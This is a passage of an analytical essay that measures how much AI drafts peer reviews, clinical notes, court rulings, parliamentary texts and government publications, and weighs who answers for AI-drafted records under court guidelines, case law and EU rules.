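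An earlier study of reviews at another conference, ICLR, did find a difference in scores. According to the summary in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), at least 15.8% of the reviews were AI-assisted, and these gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same paper. A paper's probability of acceptance rose by 3.1%. As in Abdulhai and colleagues' comparison of ICLR 2026 reviews, reviewers chose whether to use AI, so the more lenient ones may have been more likely to use it.

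The ICLR and ICML results are consistent with each other. ICLR's scores go up to 10, so 0.14 points there equal about 0.08 points on ICML's six-point scale. An effect that small would have produced a difference of 0.01 to 0.05 points between the two ICML policies, depending on how much the policy changed AI use. The confidence interval includes that whole range.

The effects may also run in different directions for different papers. Zhu, Xiong and their co-authors had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from 2022 and 2023. Its ratings were higher than human reviewers' for weak papers, but closer to theirs for strong ones. Nobody edited these reviews, so we don't know how much of that leniency a human reviewer would have kept.

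### Clinical notes

Hospitals often have the AI drafts of clinical notes, so researchers can directly measure how much of the wording doctors changed. Taylor and colleagues describe a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024, in which 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The vendor supplied edit figures for 960 of them. In the median note, the doctor's changes amounted to 9.0% of the words, and 14.9% of the notes had no changes.

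Text share is never lower than retention, so the AI wrote at least 91% of the words in at least half of the notes. Doctors differed widely in how much they edited, from one who changed 1.9% of the words to one who changed 69.3%. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4%, compared with 8.3% in family practice, though only 21 of the 960 notes came from them.

The doctors also assessed 356 drafts for errors, usually on the day of the visit. They found omissions in 18% of them, invented content in 11.5%, and details from the visit that were recorded inaccurately or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they rated at least one error as a potentially serious risk to the patient if nobody corrected it. One draft included an instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly recorded diabetes. If the sample was typical,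 about 400 of the pilot's drafts had an error this serious.

The true rate may be higher, because the doctors checked drafts of their own visits and could report only the errors they noticed. The figure also applies to drafts, so it doesn't show how many of these errors reached a signed note. We can't work that out from the 14.9% of notes without edits, since doctors presumably left a note alone more often when it was right. The doctors volunteered for the pilot. The scribe is a 2024 product, and newer ones may do better.

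At St Vincent's Hospital in Melbourne, doctors added much more text of their own. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* covers 248 notes from June and July 2025. The AI drafted about 44,600 words, and the doctors deleted 2,274 of them and added 18,140. The final notes had 54,140 words, about 6,300 fewer than those figures imply. The AI's share of the final text was between 66% and 78%, depending on which figure is wrong.

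Much of what the Melbourne doctors added appears to have been information from the visit that the AI had left out. Of 872 additions, 722 (83%) had a counterpart in the visit's transcript. This figure is approximate because the researchers used a language model to match the additions to the transcript.

These figures apply only to notes that had an AI draft. To estimate how much of a hospital's archive is AI-written, we also need to know what share of its notes had one. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, studied 14 emergency departments in the US Inova health system from May 2024 to June 2025. Clinicians used an AI scribe for 8.6% of 315,242 notes. The study's table of patient visits gives a higher figure, 42,610 of 258,980, or about 16%.

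Most clinicians got access only in March 2025, so the share of notes drafted with AI was probably well above the whole-period average in the last months. Use was voluntary, and about half of the 329 clinicians tried it. If Inova's AI-drafted notes contained about as much AI text as Melbourne's, the AI would have written roughly 6% of all the words in the emergency notes (0.086 × 0.7). This is a guess that combines figures from two different hospitals and products, but it shows how AI can write 70% of the text in the notes it drafts and still account for only a few percent of an archive.

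Kashiouris and colleagues also found that AI-assisted notes were about half as likely to contain text copied from earlier notes (9.4% compared with 18.3%). Some of the AI's text probably replaced text that clinicians would otherwise have copied, not written afresh. Clinicians spent about as long editing an AI draft as revising their own notes, which is at least mild evidence that they read the drafts before signing them.

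### Court documents

Evidence about judges comes mainly from their own reports. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey sent to a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, of whom 112 (22.3%) answered. About 62% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common purpose was legal research, which 30% mentioned.

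Very few of the 110 judges who answered this question said they used AI to write rulings. Two (1.8%) used it to draft documents for filing, such as orders and opinions, and 2.7% used it to edit them. The share who said they used AI to "make decisions" was also 1.8%, and 4.5% used it to inform decisions. LawNext, a legal news site, gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points for the survey as a whole. For a figure as close to zero as 1.8%, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 6%.

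The survey's 62% figure may be too high, because judges with an interest in AI may have been more willing to answer. The 1.8% figure is more likely to be too low as an estimate of how many judges sign AI-drafted rulings. Fifteen judges who ticked "I don't use AI in my work" had already reported using some AI tools. Law clerks do much of the drafting in many judges' offices, and several judges said they didn't know whether their staff used AI. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to underreport their staff's AI use than to overreport it.

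ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that Judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate released opinions containing false information, and that both told a US senator the errors came from staff members' use of AI. Cases like these come to light because the errors are so visible, and nobody would have a reason to look into an AI-drafted opinion that was accurate.

The question about drafting also doesn't cover reasons that a judge takes from an AI research tool. The 30% who use AI for research may therefore affect the content of rulings more than the 1.8% who use it for drafting, though the survey doesn't show how often rulings included a tool's suggestions.

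Detectors can check rulings without relying on judges' answers. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) mentions an informal analysis of this kind on federal court opinions but doesn't give its results.

*Pro Se Automation*, a study of people who go to court without a lawyer, took a random sample of 1,600 federal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, from 2019 to 2026. The share flagged for AI-generated text rose from almost zero before AI tools were available to more than 18% in 2026. Litigants and their lawyers write complaints, so this is not evidence that judges use AI. But judges often quote or adopt the parties' wording, like the judges who signed the winning lawyer's findings. AI text can therefore get into a ruling even if nobody in the judge's office has used AI, and a detector couldn't distinguish it from AI text that the office had generated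 itself.

### Parliamentary texts

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) examined written statements to the UK Parliament and motions by members of the Swedish Parliament. They trained one detector for each language on texts from 2014 to mid-2021 and on versions of the same texts that AI models had written from short summaries. They ran the detectors on 4,209 UK statements and 13,565 Swedish motions from 2021 to April 2026.

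The researchers either classified each text as a whole, or classified its paragraphs separately and counted the text if at least one looked AI-written. The UK figures are for calendar years, and the Swedish figures are for parliamentary sessions that ended in the year shown.

| Year | UK, whole text | UK, any paragraph | Sweden, whole text | Sweden, any paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% | – | – |
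| 2022 | 0.1% | 3.5% | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 0.1% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 2024 | 0.3% | 6.1% | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 0.2% | 8.1% | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2026 (to April) | 2.1% | 15.5% | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The first figure in each column tests for false alarms, because those texts were written before ChatGPT. For whole texts, the detectors made only one false alarm per country, so the later rises are hard to explain without AI. The Swedish rate rose every year, while the UK rate barely changed until 2026.

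The paragraph figures should be read with more caution, because a UK statement has about 12 paragraphs on average and wrongly flagging any one of them is enough to count the whole statement. The UK rate also rose from 2.4% in 2021 to 3.5% in 2022, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so something other than AI must have caused nearly all of that increase, perhaps a change in the subjects of the statements. If we take 3.5% as the false-alarm rate, about 12% of the UK statements in early 2026 contained an AI-written paragraph. The Swedish figure, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, is between 8% and 9%.

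These estimates assume that the detectors caught every AI-written paragraph, so the true shares could be higher. Suvanto and colleagues trained them on unedited text from only one or two models, so the detectors would more easily miss a draft that came from another model or that an aide had reworked. The results do not show whose proposals these were.

The researchers searched the texts for the names of popular models and related terms, and found no disclosure of AI use. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an international organisation of parliaments, recommends labelling AI-assisted documents, but its guidelines aren't binding.

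### Government publications

Atkinson and O'Bryan ran the detector Pangram on 3,068 documents from four US and six Chinese sources, dated either 2021 or between 2024 and 25 April 2026. They measured the share of each document's text that Pangram flagged and averaged it within each source, then across sources, so their result is the closest of the detector results to the share of text that is AI-originated.

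In 2021, the average estimated share of AI text in US and Chinese government publications was near zero. By 2026, it had reached 5% for the US sources (confidence interval 1% to 11%) and 7% for the Chinese ones (2% to 12%). The intervals overlap too much to tell which government's publications contain more AI text. Only four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant sign of AI writing.

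Two of the highest Chinese averages were 13% for the internet regulator and 11% for the science ministry. In the US, *Military Review*, an army journal, had 10%, and news from the military research agency DARPA had 8%. The White House science office and the *Federal Register*, the official journal where agencies publish rules and notices, showed no sign of AI writing, but the 2026 sample had only five documents from the White House office and 13 from DARPA.

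Many of these documents aren't decisions, since *Military Review* publishes essays and the Chinese regulator's website mixes binding rules with news and commentary. One text that Pangram flagged as entirely AI-generated was a commentary praising new measures. For several sources, the researchers collected only documents that mention AI, whose writers may be keener to use it than their colleagues. The company behind Pangram helped fund the study, and Atkinson and O'Bryan acknowledge that the detector has had little independent testing on Chinese text. They recommend using the results to decide where to look more closely.

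### The figures side by side

None of these studies measured the share of ideas that came from AI or the share of decisions that AI changed. ICML's randomised comparison came closest to measuring changed decisions, but it tested a policy. The table lists what researchers did measure. "Wording only" means that the figure would be the same whether the AI supplied the ideas or just phrased them.

| Record | Date of data | Measure | Result | How to read it |
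|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, ICML, under a ban | 2026 | Reviews with both hidden phrases | 1.5% | Firm lower bound on AI use |
| Peer reviews, ICML, under a ban | 2026 | Reviewers who admitted use | 22.5% | Probably a lower bound; covers any use |
| Peer reviews, ICML, under a ban | 2026 | Reviews not classed as human-written | 48% | Wording only; could be too high or too low |
| Peer reviews, ICLR | 2025 or earlier | AI-assisted reviews | At least 15.8% | Lower bound |
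| AI-drafted clinical notes, UC Davis | July–August 2024 | Words retained in the median note | 91% | Wording only; lower bound on text share |
| AI-drafted emergency notes, Melbourne | June–July 2025 | Text share | 66–78% | Wording only |
| All emergency notes, Inova | May 2024–June 2025 | Notes with an AI draft | 8.6% | Counts drafts, however much of them survived; probably below the later rate |
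| US federal rulings | December 2025 | Judges who draft filed documents with AI | 1.8% | Probably a lower bound; a share of judges, not of rulings |
| UK parliamentary statements | January–April 2026 | Whole texts flagged | 2.1% | Wording only; probably a lower bound |
| Swedish parliamentary motions | Autumn 2025–April 2026 | Whole texts flagged | 6.5% | Wording only; probably a lower bound |
| Government publications, US and China | January–April 2026 | Average share of text flagged | 5% and 7% | Wording only; could be too high or too low |

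## Who answers for a record that an AI drafted

A person or an organisation has to answer for a record even if an AI wrote 90% of it, because a hospital can't discipline a language model for a wrong diagnosis and a court can't fine one for an invented citation. Answering for a record can mean correcting it, explaining it, paying compensation or accepting punishment. People disagree about who should do this and whether it matters how much of the record came from the AI.

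On what we can call the signature view, whoever signs a record answers for all of it, regardless of who or what drafted it. On the control view, people should take the blame for an error only as far as they could have prevented it, so the signer sometimes deserves little blame. On the human-reasoning view, some decisions have to come from a person's own thinking, so an AI-drafted decision can wrong someone even if it is correct.

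### The signature view

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An institution needs an identifiable person who will answer for each record.
2. By signing, the signer agrees to be that person, however the text came about.
3. Anyone can check a record against the evidence and the law, and a mistake in it does the same harm whoever made it.
4. So once someone has signed, nobody needs to know what an AI contributed.

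Courts probably like this view because it leaves no room for excuses. In August 2026, Quebec's courts adopted joint guidelines for judges, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. Under them, a judge remains fully responsible for the reasoning, the facts and every citation, and can't attribute any error to the tool. The view is also easy to apply, since it doesn't require logs or saved drafts.

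A US ruling from 12 August 2026 shows how far the second premise can go. T. Matthew Phillips had sued Mari Parlade, a Nevada state judge, in federal court. Phillips alleged that Parlade had relied wholly on AI to rule on motions in a family case, "without any discretionary human thought", and argued that such a ruling is not a judicial act. This matters because US judges are immune from lawsuits for damages over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. According to the law professor Eugene Volokh, who quotes the decision at length on Reason, the court considered four things:

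- whether the act is a normal function of a judge
- whether it happened in the judge's chambers
- whether the dispute centred on a case before that judge
- whether it arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity

None of these concerns how the judge arrived at the ruling. Federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the lawsuit, holding that issuing a ruling is clearly a normal judicial function.

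Navarro decided only that the lawsuit would fail even if Parlade had used AI, and didn't find that Parlade had. The decision is a weak precedent because other courts don't have to follow a federal trial court, and because Phillips cited no authority for an essential part of his argument. Yona adds in *No Can Sue* that Phillips, a lawyer licensed in California who represented himself, may have to show why the court shouldn't declare him a vexatious litigant.

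The ruling supports the idea that a signature makes the decision the judge's own. But it also shows that a signer can be responsible for a record without having to answer to the person it harmed. As Volokh points out, Phillips could still raise the complaint on appeal in the state courts or in disciplinary proceedings. How the judge's decision was produced could matter a great deal there, and a litigant who has only the signed text would find that hard to prove.

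The signature view's weakest premise is the third. Anyone can check whether a cited case exists, but many decisions depend on whether a witness was believable or a delay was reasonable, and two careful judges could disagree about that. According to *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City*, appeals courts defer to trial judges about witnesses partly because the trial judge saw and heard them testify. That reason no longer applies if the judge signs an AI's assessment of who was telling the truth. Origin can also matter because the signer made a promise about it. Some reviewers at ICML 2026 agreed not to use AI, used it anyway, and had their own papers rejected when the organisers caught them.

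A defender of the signature view could reply that courts can protect against thoughtless signing without investigating drafts. The Supreme Court of Canada tried to do so in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013). Double Aspect's *What They Said* (2013), a legal blog post, explains that the trial judge had taken 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs from the plaintiffs' submissions. The Supreme Court disapproved but wouldn't set the judgment aside for that reason alone. According to York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013), a court may set a judgment aside if a reasonable person would conclude that the judge did not consider the issues and decide them independently and impartially. That test doesn't depend on whether the judge named the source of copied text. Mondaq's *Judicial cut and paste as acceptable as ever* quotes the Court as saying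 that attribution "tells us nothing about whether she put her mind to the issues".

This is a sensible test, but it abandons the claim that origin is irrelevant. Under *Cojocaru*, the judge must have done the thinking, which a signature doesn't establish. In *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against*, the Canadian lawyer Lee (2026) argues that a judgment written with AI assistance would likely fail the test. That seems too strong, because a judge who decides the case and then has an AI word the reasons has considered the issues. A judge who adopts an AI's verdict unread hasn't considered them, but courts presume that judges do their job, and a losing party can rarely prove otherwise. Lee makes a similar point about Quebec, where the guidelines don't require judges to disclose AI use, so the only reliable sign of it is a citation that turns out to be wrong.

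### Endorsing an opinion and authoring it

The investor Stanley Druckenmiller readily admitted writing an opinion piece with AI, and the dispute about it was partly about two claims that are easy to confuse. Rajendhran and colleagues quote Paul Gigot, who edits the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial pages, defending the piece. Gigot said that what matters is whether a piece reflects "an author's original argument", and that nobody could doubt this one was Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion".

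An opinion is genuine if the signer believes it and is ready to defend it, and an argument is original if the signer authored it. If a chatbot had suggested the whole argument and Druckenmiller had found it convincing, it would be a genuine opinion but not an original argument. Gigot's second claim, though very plausible, is therefore not evidence for the first.

Rajendhran and colleagues ran their own program on the piece. It gave a 98.3% probability that the ideas came from an AI, above its threshold of 86.3%. They caution that this is a prediction and not direct evidence of how Druckenmiller wrote it. Their program also wrongly flags about one in 20 texts in which an AI reworded a person's ideas, which is what Gigot's defence implies happened here.

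Endorsing a piece is enough to make someone responsible for it. If the piece contained a false claim, Druckenmiller and the newspaper would have to correct it, whoever thought of it. His endorsement also tells readers what a famous investor believes, which is most of what they want from an opinion piece. But they lose something if they assume the argument came from his long experience in the markets, because they may only be learning that an experienced investor read it and saw nothing wrong.

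Endorsement counts for less in a peer review, because an editor asks three reviewers for three independent judgments and doesn't get them if all three endorse the same chatbot's criticisms. The draft may also influence whether a reviewer endorses it. In the experiments with opinionated writing assistants, people adopted the views that the software suggested and sincerely reported them as their own.

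### The control view

Few people would blame a doctor for an error in a note that the hospital had given them 20 seconds to check. The control view builds on that intuition:

1. It is fair to blame someone for an error only if they had a real chance to prevent it, which takes time, access to the sources and the authority to refuse.
2. Some signers of AI drafts lack one or more of these.
3. The people who bought the software, set the workload and decided what signers can see often had more control.
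4. So a rule that the signer alone takes the blame can put it on the person with the least control.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". In a car, the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can end up absorbing the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

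Misplaced blame is unfair and can lead to more errors. Suppose that two extra minutes of review per note would prevent 20 errors in every 1,000 notes, and that each error costs 500 euros to correct. At 100 euros an hour, the hospital would spend about 3,300 euros on 33 hours of review to prevent errors costing 10,000 euros. But if the doctors who signed the notes bear 80% of the cost of errors, the hospital would save only 2,000 euros and have no financial reason to give them the extra time.

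An institution can blame the employer for an error without letting the signer off. It can require the signer to correct and explain every record, whatever the circumstances, and still make blame and compensation depend on who could have prevented the error. This answers a serious objection, which is that nobody has to sign and that every busy signer would use lack of time as an excuse if it were allowed. The employer would then point to the signature, the vendor would point to its warning that users must check the output, and the patient would have nobody to turn to. The signer's excuse is also easy to test where the employer keeps records of workload, such as how many notes a doctor signed in an hour.

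### The Mississippi orders

A case in Mississippi tests both views. In July 2025 the federal judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, vacated a later injunction and reassigned the case to a different judge.

*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports what the appeals court found in Judge Wingate's July order. The order named 11 plaintiffs who were never part of the case and two officials whom nobody had sued in those roles. It also attributed to the law four phrases that aren't in it, and cited declarations from four people who may not exist. Wingate issued a corrected version three days later, but it still cited a case that doesn't exist. The appeals court also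 thought he had misread Supreme Court precedent.

The court found much less about AI than about the errors. Robinson reports that the opinion relies on Wingate's own explanation of how the errors arose, which is that a law clerk used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft. In a sarcastic aside quoted by Arrington (2026) in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, the appeals court accuses the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", of ignoring and manipulating the law. Law360's *'Grave Errors'* summarises the opinion as holding that the judge's careless use of AI led to the false orders. In the passage that Arrington quotes, however, the court calls Wingate's exercise of judicial power careless. Only two of the three judges joined these parts of the opinion. The third joined only the last paragraph, which vacates the injunction and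 reassigns the case.

Wingate (2025) explained what happened in a letter to the director of the federal courts' administrative office. A clerk had used Perplexity to synthesise public information about the case, and someone then filed the draft before it went through the usual checks. Wingate called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight". The letter doesn't mention the nonexistent case cited in the corrected version, although a news site had questioned it in July 2025. The missed checks on the original draft don't easily explain why that citation remained after the correction.

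Wingate partly takes the signature view in the letter, blaming the review process, not the software, and accepting that checking every cited case is the judge's job. But Wingate also reports "appropriate action" over the clerk's conduct, without giving details, so the clerk bore some of the consequences too.

As a federal judge, Wingate decides how drafts move through his office, so he was not a "crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. After the errors came to light, he began requiring a second clerk to review every draft independently and staff to print out all the cited cases. Nothing in the letter suggests that he couldn't have required these checks earlier.

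The consequences still didn't match who had control. Wingate was removed from the case and harshly rebuked in public, but not sanctioned. In another case, the same appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief she had drafted with AI and failed to verify, according to 1910 and Beyond's *The Tariff Menace*. The two cases aren't fully comparable, since the lawyer had also given the court misleading answers. The teachers, students and parents who brought the Mississippi lawsuit had no say in how Wingate's office wrote its orders, yet they lost the injunction, so the state can enforce the law again while they argue their case before a new judge. They might have lost the injunction anyway, given the appeals court's view of the precedents.

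Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that an appeals judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations hadn't swayed Wingate's decision. The signed orders don't contain enough information to answer this question about decision share. A fresh decision by a different judge is one of the few remedies that work without an answer.

### The human-reasoning view

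Suppose a judge decides a custody case by tossing a coin, and the coin happens to pick the parent whom any careful judge would have picked. Most people would say that the judge wronged both parents, including the one who won. The human-reasoning view tries to explain why, and extends the explanation to AI:

1. Some decisions use public authority over a person in a way that calls for an answer to that person's arguments.
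2. An answer, in this sense, requires someone with the authority to decide to have considered the arguments and acted on the reasons they give.
3. A signer who adopts an AI's verdict and reasons without doing this has given no such answer.
4. So the decision can wrong the person even if it is correct.

Phillips made essentially this claim about the Nevada ruling. Navarro didn't reject it as a moral claim and didn't need to, because immunity depends on what kind of act a ruling is.

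Unlike a coin toss, an AI's draft depends on the arguments, and it may respond to them more fully than a tired official with four minutes per file. Judges also sometimes decide by instinct and find the reasons afterwards. Insisting on human reasoning can also make decisions less accurate. If officials working alone decide 100 of 1,000 benefit claims wrongly, and officials who simply sign AI drafts would get 50 wrong, then insisting on human reasoning leaves 50 more people with a wrong decision, and they would have a legitimate complaint of their own.

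A supporter could accept all this and reply that a wrong is sometimes worth committing. The 1,000 claimants lose something when nobody considers their arguments, but an office may be justified in imposing that loss if the AI is accurate enough. The office could then offer a hearing by a person to anyone who asks. The view is then more reasonable but less decisive, because the right to human reasoning becomes one interest among several.

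The remaining disagreement is about the second premise, specifically whether a person has to consider the arguments. The Quebec guidelines assert, without argument, that judging rests on deliberation, respect for dignity and moral responsibility, which no algorithm can fully reproduce. The answer may depend on the decision. It seems important that a person thinks through a criminal sentence, which expresses blame, or a ruling on which parent to believe, but much less important for a claim that arrived a week after the deadline.

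Judges also worry about how AI use looks. In February 2026, Fifth Circuit judges commented on a trial judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI in work on a Texas election case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI in Judicial* (2026) quotes their warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", and that the public mustn't get the impression that it is. But according to JetStream, a security company that defended the judge on its blog, it was clear from the interview that the judge had tried the AI only after finishing the opinion, to compare its output with the opinion. If so, the reasoning in the opinion was entirely the judge's own, and the judge was criticized for being open about using AI.

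### Where Quebec's courts drew the line

Quebec's guidelines are the clearest attempt so far to turn the human-reasoning view into instructions. Their background is partly judges' actual use of AI. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) acknowledges that by 2024 several judges were using AI tools personally, without oversight. Lee recounts that the newspaper *La Presse* reported in March 2026 on a Quebec judgment that cited fake cases after the judge had used AI to write it.

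The guidelines take the form of recommendations and sort a judge's tasks roughly as follows.

| Task | Advice to judges |
|---|---|
| Assessing evidence or deciding who wins | Don't use AI |
| Drafting any part of the reasons | Don't use AI |
| Correcting, rephrasing or translating the judge's own text | Possible, but not for draft judgments |
| Summarising testimony without interpreting it | Possible, with a full check against the source |
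| Building a timeline from facts that the judge has picked | Possible, with the same check |

Judges may therefore have AI polish a speech or a letter, but not a ruling. The reason seems to be confidentiality as much as principle. The courts have no approved AI system of their own, and the guidelines advise judges against giving any AI tool draft judgments or notes on current cases. The courts plan to revise the guidelines periodically and mention secure tools as one reason, so this restriction may be temporary.

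In the Cour supérieure du Québec's announcement *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), four chief justices state that an AI can't do even part of the work of judging. The permission to use an AI to summarise testimony is hard to reconcile with that. The guidelines let an AI help only with descriptive selection, which restates what someone said and in what order, and not with normative selection, which determines what is relevant or credible. But a summary has to leave things out, and choosing what to leave out is a judgment of relevance. If an AI had summarised the visit of the woman with the cough and dropped the blood-pressure tablet, every remaining sentence would still have been descriptive. A judge who checked the whole summary against the recording could catch such an omission, but would save little time.

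An optional checklist at the end deals with anchoring more directly. Judges can use it to check whether they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and whether they kept a trace of it. A judge who does both has good evidence of having done the reasoning. But the guidelines neither require that trace nor give anyone else a right to see it.

In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), the lawyer Dmitry Shniger objects that the guidelines don't tell judges how to use AI properly. This isn't entirely fair, since they name permitted tasks and the checks that go with them. But judges have no approved tool and may enter almost no case material into AI tools, so many may find little use for the permissions. Some could keep using AI privately, and the courts would then know even less about it than before.

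### European rules that depend on human review

Two European laws apply different rules depending on whether a person stands between the AI and the result. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act concerns text that an organisation publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. If an AI generated or manipulated the text, the organisation has to disclose this, unless two conditions hold:

- the text has gone through human review or editorial control
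- a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it

The Act became law in 2024 and set this duty to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act. Within this article, the proposal gave extra time only for AI developers' separate duty to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable way.

If a European newspaper published a piece like Druckenmiller's after its editors had reviewed it, it wouldn't have to mention the AI. The exemption doesn't depend on who had the ideas or how much of the draft survived, and the Act doesn't define how thorough the review has to be. Clinical notes and police reports are mostly outside the rule because nobody publishes them to inform the public.

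The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is stricter about what counts as human involvement. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, people can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own side and contest the decision.

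Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so it may not apply if an official makes the final decision. European data-protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that token human involvement is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The EU's highest court went further in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, in which a bank had refused a loan to a woman with a poor score from a German credit agency. The court ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 but kept the distinction between solely automated and other decisions.

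Article 22 is thus concerned more with how much of the decision the AI made than with how much of the text it wrote, and a signature alone doesn't satisfy it. But it's hard to enforce. An official who agrees with 97 of 100 AI refusals may be rubber-stamping them or carefully checking a good system, and the signed refusals look the same either way.

### What the exemptions hide, and the case for them

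Both laws reward organisations for adding a person, which can make AI's contribution harder to see. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles on public affairs. People write 50 of them alone and an AI drafts the other 50, of which editors review 40. The newspaper has to label only the ten that no editor reviewed. Readers who see those labels may assume that people wrote the other 90 articles, although an AI drafted 40 of them. If an editor skims the last ten too, the newspaper doesn't have to label any articles.

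Article 22 works similarly. An organisation that makes a solely automated decision has to tell the person so and give meaningful information about the logic behind it. That duty doesn't apply if an official has genuinely reviewed an AI's recommendation, so the person may receive a signed letter that doesn't mention AI. For uses it classes as high-risk, such as credit scoring and public benefits, the AI Act also requires organisations to tell people even when AI only assists with a decision about them. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the Commission's 2025 proposal would postpone them to December 2027 at the latest.

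There is still a good case for the exemptions. They give organisations a reason to have someone check the text, and a false claim in a reviewed article harms readers less often than one in an unreviewed article. They also ensure that somebody can be sued. If every text with any AI involvement had to be labelled, the survey of ICML reviewers suggests that most texts might carry a label, and it would soon mean very little. Labels could also make readers distrust accurate text, which would give writers a reason to hide their use of AI.

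These arguments are strongest for newspapers, whose readers mainly need someone to take responsibility for the facts. They are weaker for records used as evidence of what the signer saw or thought. Police reports are such records, and California law requires police to disclose the use of AI and keep the first draft even though an officer has reviewed and signed the report.

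## What auditors and appeal bodies can learn from such records

People who check a record later, such as appeal judges, hospital auditors and insurers, rely on it for evidence of what happened and for the signer's reasons. Some also use signed records to judge an AI system, by counting how often its answer matched the one a person signed. Both uses are harder when nobody can tell which parts of a record came from an AI draft.

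### Evidence of what happened

Suppose the woman with the cough complains that her doctor overlooked her blood-pressure tablet, and her note doesn't mention any medication. An auditor who has only the note can't tell whether she never mentioned the tablet, the doctor didn't hear her, or the AI left it out, and each of these needs a different remedy.

An institution may know that it uses AI but not know which of its records the AI influenced. At the University Hospital Salzburg, software checked stroke patients' brain scans for bleeding, and radiologists could look at its results while they wrote their reports. But nobody documented whether they did, as Endler, Ouaret and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment*. If the software and the report both identify a bleed, a later reader can't tell whether the radiologist found it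 independently.

An institution can also remove the evidence. When Mississippi pointed out the errors in Judge Wingate's July 2025 order, the court removed the order from the public docket and, without explanation, put up a corrected version backdated to the original day. According to Robinson, the state asked the court to restore the original as a superseded order, but the court refused and called the inaccuracies "clerical". The appeals judges could read the original only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion, and they wrote that they were "lucky" it had.

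### Reasons on appeal

In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, Argentina, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for a robbery at a flat. His lawyer appealed, partly because the judge had accepted security-camera footage and an expert report as evidence. The appeal judges found a line in Spanish just above the part of the ruling that dealt with these objections. It translates as "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel concluded that the trial judge had used a generative AI assistant.

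The leftover line shows that a chatbot reworded the reasons on a point that mattered to the appeal, but not whether it also supplied them. The judge might have pasted in a complete analysis and asked for a tidier version, or asked the chatbot how to answer the defence. The appeal court overturned the conviction because the judge had used AI without human oversight or traceability, according to the AI Incident Database's *Justice overturned* (2025). No party had asked for this. A later decision from the Poder Judicial del Chubut, the province's judiciary, records that prosecutors challenged the annulment.

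Other courts have reacted differently to unreliable reasons. *Acting Judge Told to Explain Possible Ai 'Hallucinations' in Judgment* (Broughton, 2026) describes a South African dispute between parents over where their children should go to school. The judgment contained at least 11 fictitious or inaccurate citations, but three appeal judges found that its result was correct and let it stand. One of them referred the acting judge to the Legal Practice Council for investigation. Two months later, a labour court in Johannesburg set aside a ruling whose author had relied on a judgment that doesn't exist (Broughton, *Labour Court slams CCMA commissioner for relying on AI hallucination*). Marval's *Ruling Annulled due to Unverified Citations Using AI* reports that an Argentine appeal court also annulled a decision about fees after neither a library nor the lower court could find the cited sources.

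The difference may depend partly on how much the appeal body needs the original reasons. Bad reasons do less damage if it can work out the right answer from the evidence. But if it normally defers to the first judge, for example on whether a witness was believable, it has little to rely on once it can't trust that the reasons are the judge's own.

*The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (apd.cat, 2026) reports that a magistrate in Spain faces disciplinary proceedings after leaving questions to ChatGPT in the text of a ruling. Like the false information in the US opinions, these errors drew attention because they were easy to see, so the cases are a poor guide to how often or how well judges use AI.

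### Grading an AI on records it helped to write

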